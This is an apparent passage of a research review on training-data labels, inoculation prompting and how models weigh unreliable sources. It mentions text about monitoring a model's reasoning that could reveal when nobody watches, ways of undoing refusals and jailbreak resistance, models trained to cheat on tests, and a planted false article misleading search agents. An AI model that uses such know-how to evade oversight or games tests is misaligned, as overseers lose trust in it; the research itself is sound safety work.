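The model trained on 4chan was more toxic to begin with but less toxic after every correction. The team suggests that a model with few examples of abuse represents it together with unrelated ideas, so trying to suppress one disturbs the others. Consistent with this, toxicity was slightly easier to detect with linear probes inside the models trained on 4chan. The benefit of steering peaked at 10 per cent and then declined. Strong steering also made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect on this.

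Tice and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Their model whose training included text about misbehaving AI throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary model. But the models given such text only near the end of training still made more, so bad examples can do harm even when they are corrected afterwards. The 4chan result also depends on somebody making the correction, which a developer who releases a pretrained model to the public can't count on.

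Removal remains the better choice when the knowledge itself is dangerous, because improving the model's attitude towards it would not be enough. Tice and colleagues mention text that explains how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when nobody is watching. They also cite work in which filtering left models ignorant of dangerous technical subjects.

For factual claims, historians have a further reason to keep bad sources. The letters Vrain-Lucas forged are worthless as evidence about Pascal but excellent evidence about forgery, and a historian who had read only genuine letters would be easier to fool. Deleting a mostly unreliable forum from the training data also removes its accurate posts, along with the examples from which a model could learn that the forum is unreliable.

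Each of these experiments changes the training text itself, so none of them shows what a model would do with the same text if it knew the source. When Tice and colleagues filter out a story about a murderous computer, the model can learn neither the story nor that it is fiction. To test source labels, researchers would keep the story in every model's training data, labeling it as fiction for one model and with a random code for another.

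## Labels and commentary meant to shape conduct

No team has yet run that test, but several have kept unwanted text in the training data and added labels to it, such as tags, warnings or moral comments. Most of these labels mark a text as harmful or acceptable rather than accurate or inaccurate, because the researchers wanted to change how models act.

### Good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had an automatic scorer rate every sentence of the training text. In one experiment it looked for abuse, in another for personal details such as phone numbers, and in a third it checked lines of Python code against the language's style guide. Each sentence $s_i$ then received a tag $c_i$, which was "good" if its score reached a threshold and "bad" if not. The loss was

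$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\log P_\theta(c_1, s_1, c_2, s_2, \dots, c_n, s_n)$$

The tags, unlike Gao and colleagues' web addresses, counted toward the training loss, so the model also learned to predict how its next sentence would score. Korbak and colleagues prompted the finished model with the "good" tag to get acceptable text.

They compared the tags with other ways of using the same scores.

| Method | What happens to bad text | Result |
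|---|---|---|
| Tags | It stays, marked "bad" | Large improvement, little loss of ability |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average score go, and the rest repeat | Large improvement, but the greatest loss of ability on two of the three tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to make its words less probable | Large improvement for abuse, small for the other two |
| Weighting by score (two versions) | It counts for less | Slight improvement, clear loss of ability |

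The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. The team drew 4,096 samples from each and scored them for abuse. The average score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained with tags, about a thirteenth as much. No other method beat the tags on both acceptability and general ability in any of the three tasks. The team measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's.

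The comparison with filtering is slightly uneven, because the filter removed whole documents while the tags graded single sentences. Tagging by sentence seems to matter, since Korbak and colleagues found that it worked substantially better than tagging by document. Historians would expect this result, because their rule is to judge every statement separately.

Adding the tags earlier in training also helped. The model's score for leaking personal details was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. The team then had another language model search for prompts that would make each model misbehave. After ten rounds, the model with tags throughout leaked about as much as a model tagged late had leaked after one, but its score was still rising and showed no sign of levelling off.

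These figures show how well a user can control the model more than how it tends to behave on its own, because the "good" tag was present whenever it wrote. The scorer that had assigned the tags also graded the results. The model learned to write abusively after "bad" as well as politely after "good", and the later studies come closer to showing how it behaves with neither tag.

### A warning inside the text

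Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with a special warning token. They inserted it at a random 5 per cent of positions in every passage their classifiers judged unsafe, and never in safe text. Rates of 3 and 10 per cent worked less well.

A model trained this way can predict when a warning is due, and the team used that prediction to steer the model's output. At each step, the program holds several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the warning token is to come next after each one. It discards the half with the highest probability of a warning and keeps the most probable of the remaining continuations. The method still relies on a label, though the user doesn't supply it.

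Besides using the warning, the team rewrote unsafe pages to explain their dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and produced moral lessons from those conversations. To see what each part contributed, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after post-training and a further round of training on school mathematics. Even harmless training of this kind often undoes a model's refusals.

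| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the warning token | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but their own figures show a reduction of 5.1 points from moral education, 8.5 from the refusals and about 12 from the warning token. They added these parts in a fixed order, so each figure depends on which parts had already been added.

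They also report that adding the warning only after pretraining left the rate at about 30 per cent, and conclude that the warning has to come early. But the late-warning model seems to have had standard pretraining, without the rewritten pages, refusals or lessons. If so, those measures could explain much of the gap, since they had brought the rate down to 20 per cent without a warning.

### A note in the margin

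Minder and colleagues attached a comment instead of a tag. They used a safety classifier built by Maini's team to pick out every harmful document in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. These documents made up about 5.5 per cent of the text, and the researchers also selected an equal amount of harmless text. Another language model then wrote a short reflection on each document, averaging 53 tokens. It worked from a constitution, a written list of values with numbered articles, and cited the articles that applied.

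The reflection appeared at a random point in the document and commented only on the text before it. It was written in the first person and began with the same marker that would later open the assistant's turn in conversation. The model was therefore trained on comments about web pages in what would become its own voice, long before post-training.

The team compared models trained with these reflections to two trained without them. The reflections appeared from the start, only at the end of pretraining, or at both stages. Of the two models without reflections, one was ordinary and the other was filtered, meaning it saw the harmful documents but did not train on their tokens. All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

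The models trained with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest of the 16 values, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The model with early reflections chose the risky option in the dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model when both had 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The difference was only about 2 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

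Starting the reflections early matters for the choices in the dilemmas, but apparently not for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. In the team's first report, on the smaller models, reflections from the start cut successful attacks to 1.7 per cent, 63 per cent fewer than with ordinary pretraining. Filtering did not help. In that report, early reflections also gave better resistance than late ones. But in the full paper, which used more kinds of attack, models of both sizes with reflections only at the end resisted as well as those with reflections from the start, or slightly better.

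The refusals were also easier to undo. Replacing the marker at test time, or suppressing the internal direction associated with refusing, made every model vulnerable, and the models with reflections lost the most. The early models kept their lead on values under both treatments. Training the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened their values and raised one direct attack's success rate from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely reversed both effects.

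A historian's marginal note resembles these reflections but serves a different purpose. For example, a careful reader of Marbot's story of the Danube crossing might note in the margin that the Austrian corps was on the other bank that night. The note adds outside evidence about one statement and is equally useful whoever wrote it. The model that wrote the reflections had only the page and the constitution to work from, so it could label a passage cruel but could not check whether a date was wrong.

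The effect of the reflections depended heavily on who was speaking. When the team rewrote them in the third person, as most marginal notes are, the smaller models' scores on questions about the constitution fell almost to the ordinary model's level. Neutral summaries did no better. The model was probably learning a character who makes such comments, and post-training then gave that character the assistant's role. If it had mainly been learning what to think of each document, third-person comments should have taught it nearly as much.

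Some of the content did carry over from pretraining. For each of five articles of the constitution in turn, the team removed every conversation that cited it from post-training. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article 21 per cent as often as it would have without the removal, while the ordinary model never cited it. Citing an article doesn't amount to acting on it, as Hills's Eleanor shows, but the model can only have learned of the missing article in pretraining.

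### Giving bad behaviour an excuse

Post-training examples often teach something useful and something unwanted together. An answer may be well informed but flattering, or a program may pass its tests by cheating. In 2025, two teams independently found an odd remedy called inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask the model for the bad behaviour during training.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of training a model on code that cheats. They add an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Across four settings, this method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skill. Instructions that brought out the behaviour most strongly before training tended to work best.

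The loss formula suggests why. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose that a model asked to write a program would cheat with probability 0.01, or 0.9 if told to cheat. The push towards cheating is 0.99 without the instruction but only 0.1 with it, because the instruction already makes cheating likely. Similarly, a historian learns little about an envoy's character from a flattering letter if the envoy was under orders to flatter.

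Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that the effect can be selective. In a toy case, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English.

The instruction has to mean something to the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues' finding that meaningless prompts were not very effective, and therefore teaches the model a new word for the bad trait before using that word as the prompt. Source labels may also work poorly if the model hasn't learned what they mean. Gao and colleagues' random strings did work, but their models had billions of tokens of pretraining from which to learn what the strings meant.

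The method also has side effects. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed prompt can make the good behaviour depend on that prompt as well as the bad, so that both fade when the prompt is removed. Rewording the prompt from example to example restores the good behaviour, but also some of the bad. Another limitation is that no prompt reliably brings out certain traits. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* describes a rival method that can suppress such traits. It puts the unwanted trait in a small set of extra parameters, which the developer removes before release.

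### Moving the label earlier

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to establish a label's meaning before post-training. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on 300 million tokens of documents about that token, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents described a quarantine in which AI systems misbehave so that researchers can study them, and said that the systems behave well everywhere else. Many of the documents included a marginal note. In one, an assistant plays down the signs of a heart attack, and a researcher's comment explains what is wrong with the advice and what the assistant would normally say.

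The team then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the quarantine token in the prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 31.5 percentage points less often than a model with no such preparation. Other kinds of misalignment fell by about 20 points. In some versions, the advice was also written in German or Shakespearean English, and the model still carried those styles over to ordinary prompts.

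One control makes the result more convincing. Another model had the same words in its fine-tuning prompts but had not been trained on the documents explaining them, and its misalignment did not fall. The reduction therefore depended on the documents about the label.

But ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special midtraining, reduced dangerous advice further and did about as well on the rest. The result did not replicate reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which covers hazardous scientific knowledge, addresses that kind of risk by placing its token where only the company running the model can write it.

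### Whether to label everything

*Inoculate Everything*, a short article from 2026, proposed extending the idea to all training, including pretraining. The developer would put a description of the situation before every text of uncertain quality. The simplest description would be "Complete this untrusted pretraining document". A separator that users cannot type would divide the description from the text. The hope is that a model will learn to imitate bad text without coming to treat that behavior as its own.

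The article reports no experiments, but it describes what could go wrong. A model that sees the same sentence before every document may memorise it and ignore it. If most examples of some task involve cheating, the model may learn to cheat at that task regardless of the description. The model also needs to learn how it should behave, which it can't get from a warning about other people's text. The article suggests using trusted documents about good conduct to teach this, but leaves open when to add them.

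Within days, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an answer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model needs contrast in its training examples. If the same instruction precedes every example, nothing shows the model that the good behaviour should continue without the instruction, or that the bad behaviour should stop. The encyclopedia and forum arithmetic leads to the same conclusion, because a label placed before every document doesn't help the model tell them apart, and it is left with their average.

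Their alternative needs a few examples known to be clean. In the setting where a model should learn to write in French but not in capitals, Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated 250 clean answers to fill 1,250 of the 5,000 training examples. These answers followed varied prompts, including a request to be a supportive assistant, a fact about snow leopards and an order not to write in capitals. The other 3,750 answers, in French and in capitals, kept the usual instruction.

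The team tested this in six settings, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with three runs each. In every setting, models trained with the selective method showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with a uniform instruction, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of this, because repeating them just as often under the uniform instruction improved the result but still fell short of the selective method.

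Bad examples mistakenly sorted in with the clean ones brought the unwanted trait back, but putting the instruction on clean examples did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example shows harmful conduct should therefore label it. The same advice may be wrong for reliability labels, because marking a sound source as unreliable could leave the model with fewer true beliefs.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Inoculate Everything* also calls for descriptions that vary with the text, and its author replied that selective labelling is a richer form of the same idea. On the narrower question of one uniform warning, all the evidence supports the Center. That evidence comes entirely from fine-tuning experments with two traits at a time and clean examples that the team created for the purpose. Nobody in this exchange tested a pretraining corpus, where a developer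 would have to find the clean examples among billions of pages.

### What the results say about values

Whether an experiment bears on values depends on what it measured, and on whether the label was still there at the time.

| Study | What the text carries | Present in the main test? | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | A good or bad tag | Yes, "good" | Abuse, private details, code style |
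| Maini and colleagues | A warning token | Not in the prompt, but it can guide the search | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Minder and colleagues | A first-person reflection | No reflection, but the marker before it | Choices in dilemmas, knowledge of the constitution, jailbreaks |
| Wichers and colleagues | A request for the bad behaviour | No | The bad behaviour itself |
| O'Brien and colleagues | A token with a learned meaning | No | Dangerous advice and wider misalignment |

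Minder and colleagues have the best evidence about values, because their models changed priorities in dilemmas that were not in the training data, and the change survived post-training. But the researchers added about 2.7 billion tokens of moral commentary. Like the stories of well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues used, this commentary is extra text with its own lesson, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of labelling existing training documents.

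Inoculation prompting isolates the label's effect better. The training answers are identical with and without the instruction, but the model's later behaviour differs. So telling a model something about a text can change the dispositions it learns from that text, at least in fine-tuning. However, the instruction works by asking for the behaviour, while a label such as "this site is often wrong" only describes the source. A model given that label could learn to doubt the site's facts while still picking up its manners and priorities, a possibility none of these experiments tests.

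### The missing experiment

A direct test would train three groups of models from scratch on identical documents with different labels. The first group would get true reliability grades, based on how many of each site's claims had proved correct. The second would get the same grades shuffled. The third would get a blank placeholder of the same length, because Fan and colleagues found that even blank tokens help a little. In the first two groups, a tenth of the documents would carry the placeholder instead of a grade, so that the models could work without grades.

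The shuffling should move grades between whole sites rather than individual pages. If each page got a random grade, the labels would no longer group a site's pages together, and that grouping alone seems to explain much of the benefit in earlier pretraining runs. Giving each site another site's grade keeps its pages grouped and removes only the link between grade and reliability.

Testing whether a model's values depend on its sources' reliability requires a further precaution, because careful sites may also be politer, and a model that learned more from them could become politer without having weighed their reliability. The researchers could add invented publications, some accurate and some careless, whose claims other documents confirm or refute. In half the runs, the accurate publications would put honesty before kindness and the careless ones kindness before honesty, and in the other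 half these priorities would be reversed. If the model adopted the accurate publications' priority in both sets of runs, it would be letting a source's factual record influence its values. That influence would not make the values better, since an accurate source can be callous.

The researchers would test each model without grades, once after pretraining and again after identical post-training that avoided honesty and kindness as topics. They would ask factual questions to see which publications' claims the model believed, present it with dilemmas, and give it tasks that required it to act. The factual questions are necessary because if true grades did not affect even the model's beliefs, finding no effect on its values would mean little.

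| Result without labels | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| True grades differ from shuffled ones on facts and values | The model applies a source's record to both |
| They differ on facts only | The grades change beliefs but not values |
| True and shuffled grades match, and both differ from the placeholder | Grouping matters, and the accuracy of the grades does not |
| They differ before post-training but not after | Post-training removes the effect |

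Testing three kinds of label with two pairings of accuracy and values, three times each, would take 18 runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about $10^{21}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 700 hours for one run, and all 18 would take about 13,000 chip-hours. But at that size, Minder and colleagues' reflections barely affected responses to the dilemmas. Running the experiment at their larger size, where the effect was clear, would take roughly nine times as much computing.

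## How finished models weigh sources

Assistants often answer questions using web pages that a search tool has put in the prompt, usually with their addresses. The model writes an answer even when the pages disagree. Researchers can study how it chooses between them without access to its training data. They usually invent conflicting versions of a fact, so that the model can't already know the answer, then attach a source to each version and see which one the model adopts.

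### Government offices, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Whose Facts Win?* Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or event, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The team recorded the probability the model gave each version when neither table had a source, then named a source above each table and measured the change. If the probability of one version rises from 0.55 to 0.75 when its table is labeled with a government office and the other with a social media account, the preference for the office is 20 percentage points. The team also invented the sources, so that the reputations of real newspapers would not affect the result.

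Every model preferred a version with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 ranked both government offices and newspapers above named individuals and social media accounts, and government came first in the combined ranking. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

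The ranking is a sensible default, since a registry office is usually more reliable about a birth date than a stranger. But it ignores what a particular source could know about the matter. Schuster and colleagues mention a classic 1951 study in which Americans found an individual, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*.

The model also can't check that the named source made the statement. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing in the prompt verifies the source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, then asked again with an added sentence saying that someone had chosen a particular wrong option. When a model had first answered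 correctly, it switched to that wrong option 41 per cent of the time if the sentence named "a subject expert" and 12.5 per cent of the time if it named "most people". The rate for the expert ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 66 per cent for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. When the expert's choice was correct, the models' accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent without advice. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. But the sentence citing the expert gave no name, field or argument, so a forger could write it as easily as an expert.

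### Copies counted as witnesses

In another test, Schuster and colleagues had social media accounts contradict a government office, which most models had trusted more, and gave the accounts more space in the prompt.

| How the prompt presents the social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |
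| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Showing the social media table twice made every model prefer it to the government's version, even when both copies came from the same account. When two accounts shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's version. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of witnesses, which is the opposite of what the historians' criterion of independence requires.

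Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened its effect but mostly did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answers with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent in conflicts between a government office and unattributed text, and kept 72 per cent of the original preference for the office. The training had used only newspapers and named individuals, so the improvement extended to a new kind of source.

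Real reprints usually appear under different names. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this case with news reports, measuring how often four models accepted a claim.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
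| Three copies, with a note that they have one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Three copies of one report provide about as much evidence as the report itself, so each column should stay close to its first figure. Without the note, both Gemini models stayed within 12 points of that figure, although Flash accepted nearly every claim anyway. When the note revealed the copying, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, as if the note were a warning that the report was false. The note had little effect on the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. A label that reveals copying is therefore useful only if the model interprets it correctly.

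Some newer models account better for whether sources are independent when the prompt states where each message came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) built 500 scenarios in which messengers pass on other people's observations. In one comparison, two messengers delivered the same conclusion, either from a single original record or from two separate ones. Having separate records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. With Qwen3.5-27B, the effects were in the order a historian would favor: repeating a report changed choices by 2 points, having a second messenger deliver it by 6, and giving that messenger a separate record by 59.

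This ability is not dependable, however. When Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, GPT-5.4 still responded strongly to independence, but the effect on GPT-6 Sol fell below 1 point. The scenarios also gave the models information that a historian would have to work out, as Bloch did when he concluded that Pelet had probably heard the Danube story from Marbot.

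### Knowing who is reliable and acting on it

A model can identify a source as unreliable and still follow it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each model's first answer, the researchers told it that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, and the team took their reliability scores from a composite of several published ratings.

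Write $P_1$ for the model's first answer, $P_2$ for its second, $C$ for the site's claim and $T$ for the truth. The size of the change and the benefit of moving to the claim are

$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2| \qquad\qquad I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

If the truth is 40 and the model first answers 50, a claim of 80 has a benefit of 10 − 40 = −30, so the model should keep its first answer. Source discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and the site's reliability, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and $I$. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

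Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Larger and newer models had better truth discernment, reaching 0.22 in GPT-5, but their source discernment was no better. The models' responses correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03).

These correlations partly reflect the mix of questions in the test, because a change from 10 million to 20 million counts as far larger than one from 4 to 8, whatever the source. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared reliable and unreliable sites on the same question with the same degree of error. The more reliable site produced the larger change in 51 or 52 per cent of pairs, when chance would give 50, so the effect of reliability is indeed weak.

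To locate it, they had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The models' ratings and the published ratings | 0.41 |
| Changes in answers and the published ratings | 0.089 |
| Changes in answers and the models' own ratings | 0.46 |

The models judged the sites moderately well but only partly acted on their judgements. Because both steps were imperfect, a site's real reliability had little connection to its influence. Writing down a rating first increased source discernment, so users can improve it somewhat by asking the model to rate each site before answering. Writing the rating first may also inflate the 0.46, because a model that has just written a low score may be following its own text.

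The newest results are more encouraging for some models. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, two sources disagreed, and the prompt said that one had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped these records and changed nothing else. If nothing else favours either source, the best policy is always to follow the one with the better record, so the swap should reverse every choice.

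| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could say which source had the better record, but they ranged from using that knowledge fully to not using it at all. GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a frontier model can act on what it knows about its sources. This is compatible with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding, because a record of seven out of eight in the prompt is much easier to use than the reputation of a real news site, which a model has to recall from training.

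Small changes to the prompt also made a large difference. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1 to 26 points. Arranging the facts by source added nothing. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence, which did not give away the answer, raised the effect to 64 points.

### Advice declared to be worthless

When a prompt states how often an adviser is right, Bayes' rule gives the exact weight that the advice deserves. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small reasoning models four-choice questions with a prediction from someone who "is correct with probability" $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The predictor names option X with probability $r$ if X is right and $(1-r)/3$ if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore

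$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25 per cent accuracy the ratio is 1, and the prediction should change nothing. At 0 per cent it should rule the option out, since an adviser who is always wrong is informative. The researchers sampled 200 or more answers to each question, with and without the prediction, and measured the average change in log-odds. Converted into multiples of the odds, the results were:

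| Declared accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 0 | × 7.4 | × 5.6 |
| 5% | × 0.16 | × 12.5 | × 4.5 |
| 25% | × 1 | × 14.8 | × 4.9 |
| 75% | × 9 | × 27 | × 5.4 |
| 95% | × 57 | × 54 | × 6.8 |

The models were much more likely to choose an option when a source that was never right named it. Qwen chose that option 79 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Gemma gave nearly the same weight to every adviser. Qwen is about right at 95 per cent, but only because its figures start far too high and rise from there.

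Both models responded to negative information. When a professor thought that the answer was *not* X, the odds of X fell to about a twentieth of their original value in Qwen and a fifth in Gemma. But when a source with a declared accuracy of zero suggested X, the models apparently did not treat this as evidence against X. Advice from the user's dog multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma, while advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied them by about 1.5 in both. The malicious hint is ambiguous, because it reports what the actor thinks, and a liar may well know the right answer. But an explicit warning not to trust a quoted passage also reduced the passage's influence without removing it.

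These models are small enough to run on a laptop, and Guo and colleagues lacked the resources to take as many samples from large ones. Ravikiran and Vohra tried a cruder version on their four larger models. They told each model that a source was correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, but the source always chose a wrong option. The figures are the percentages of initially correct answers that each model gave up for the source's choice.

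| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma and Claude responded to the source's stated reliability, while Qwen gave way equally often whatever the figure was. GPT-5.4 seldom changed its answer and nearly ignored the figure, which fits its weak response to track records in Zhang and colleagues' test. How often a model should give way to a source that is 90 per cent reliable depends on how sure it was beforehand, which Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure.

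### How far a good record reaches

A single reliability figure implies that a source is equally good on every subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested whether models apply a source's track record only to the subjects where it was earned. The prompt contained the full log of river-level forecasts that two inhabitants of an invented village made over twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then gave causes for local events, blaming a summer fever, for example, on either the goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground. Six models rated from 0 to 100 how likely each explanation was to be true.

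Five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster, but rated spiritual explanations at most 6 points higher. When that forecaster credited his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, his advantage on natural explanations shrank in every model.

The spiritual claims started with ratings near zero, which may have limited how much a good source could raise them. Guan therefore repeated the test, this time set in a village where everyone believes in spirits, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The difference between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. The models were also playing a villager in the repeated test, so they may have been acting out a believer's views.

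It is less clear that the record should have carried over to claims about natural causes. Someone who forecasts a river well has no special knowledge of fevers, just as Bloch's doctor is a poor witness to the bedroom furniture. Llama 3.3 was the only one of the six models to use the log almost exclusively for new river forecasts, which made it the closest to historians' practice on this point.

Guan also compared models with people. In an earlier study across 24 countries, people rated meaningless New Age sentences 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when they came from a physicist than when they came from a spiritual leader. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age vocabulary with terms such as "entropy", the models mostly preferred the physicist, although the sentences were still meaningless. The models were matching the speaker to the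 vocabulary, which is a poor way to judge competence. Each version used only two sentences, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Fiction and other unreliable pages

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models take account of a text's purpose. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, internet forums and fan fiction. One encyclopedia article put an agency's budget at $11 billion, while a mother in a short story recalled reading that it was $9.5 billion. They gave every document a web address and instructed the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

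The error rates below are for cases where the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the story has the answer, and the model should decline | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 71.3% |
| The story and the encyclopedia give different answers | 24.3% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
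| The model writes a factual summary using both | 29.5% | 48.7% | 33.5% | 6.7% |

Models that reason before answering (all those tested except GPT-4o) nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the story. But they usually repeated the story's figure when they had no better source, and some included its invented details in a summary. They could rank the sources but seldom rejected one as too poor to use. An encyclopedia article on the same subject protects such a model from a bad page, but people often search for things no encyclopedia covers.

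In one example from Ahdritz and Kleiman, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing to be used with caution, but Gemini then named a grant programme that existed only in the story. The team also inserted conflicting details into pairs of real news articles. Gemini sometimes gave no answer because the articles disagreed, even though it described the one from Reuters as more trustworthy.

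The hardest task is ambiguous because the agency existed only in the story, so a model could take the question to be about the story. The instruction to ignore dubious sources makes this reading less plausible, but a test with real agencies in fictional settings would be fairer. The models tested are also old now, and the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models suggests that later models may do better.

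### Agents that choose what to read

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model the relevant documents. An agent that can search can also look for corroboration. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four miniature webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, 43 per cent of them unreliable by design. An agent could run up to 100 rounds of searching and reading before it answered. In half of the trials, the researchers placed a false article with invented statistics and studies at the top of the first search results. Several other articles supported the truth, while typically only one supported the falsehood.

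| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents did not search more when they met the false article. GPT-5 used its tools 6.5 times per question in ordinary trials and 6.6 times in trials with the false article, and the agents' stated confidence stayed high. People using the same search tool answered 98 per cent of questions correctly without the false article and 93 per cent with it. This was a small sample from one of the four webs, and the participants knew that the web was artificial, but their results show that there was enough evidence to find the right answers.

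Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents trust whatever comes first. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never placed the false article lower down. The false article was also easier to use, because they wrote it for the topic of the question, whereas no single true article contained the complete answer. An agent that stops as soon as it has something to report would fail in the same way whatever order the articles were in. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results may not apply to current agents.

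### Where the habits come from

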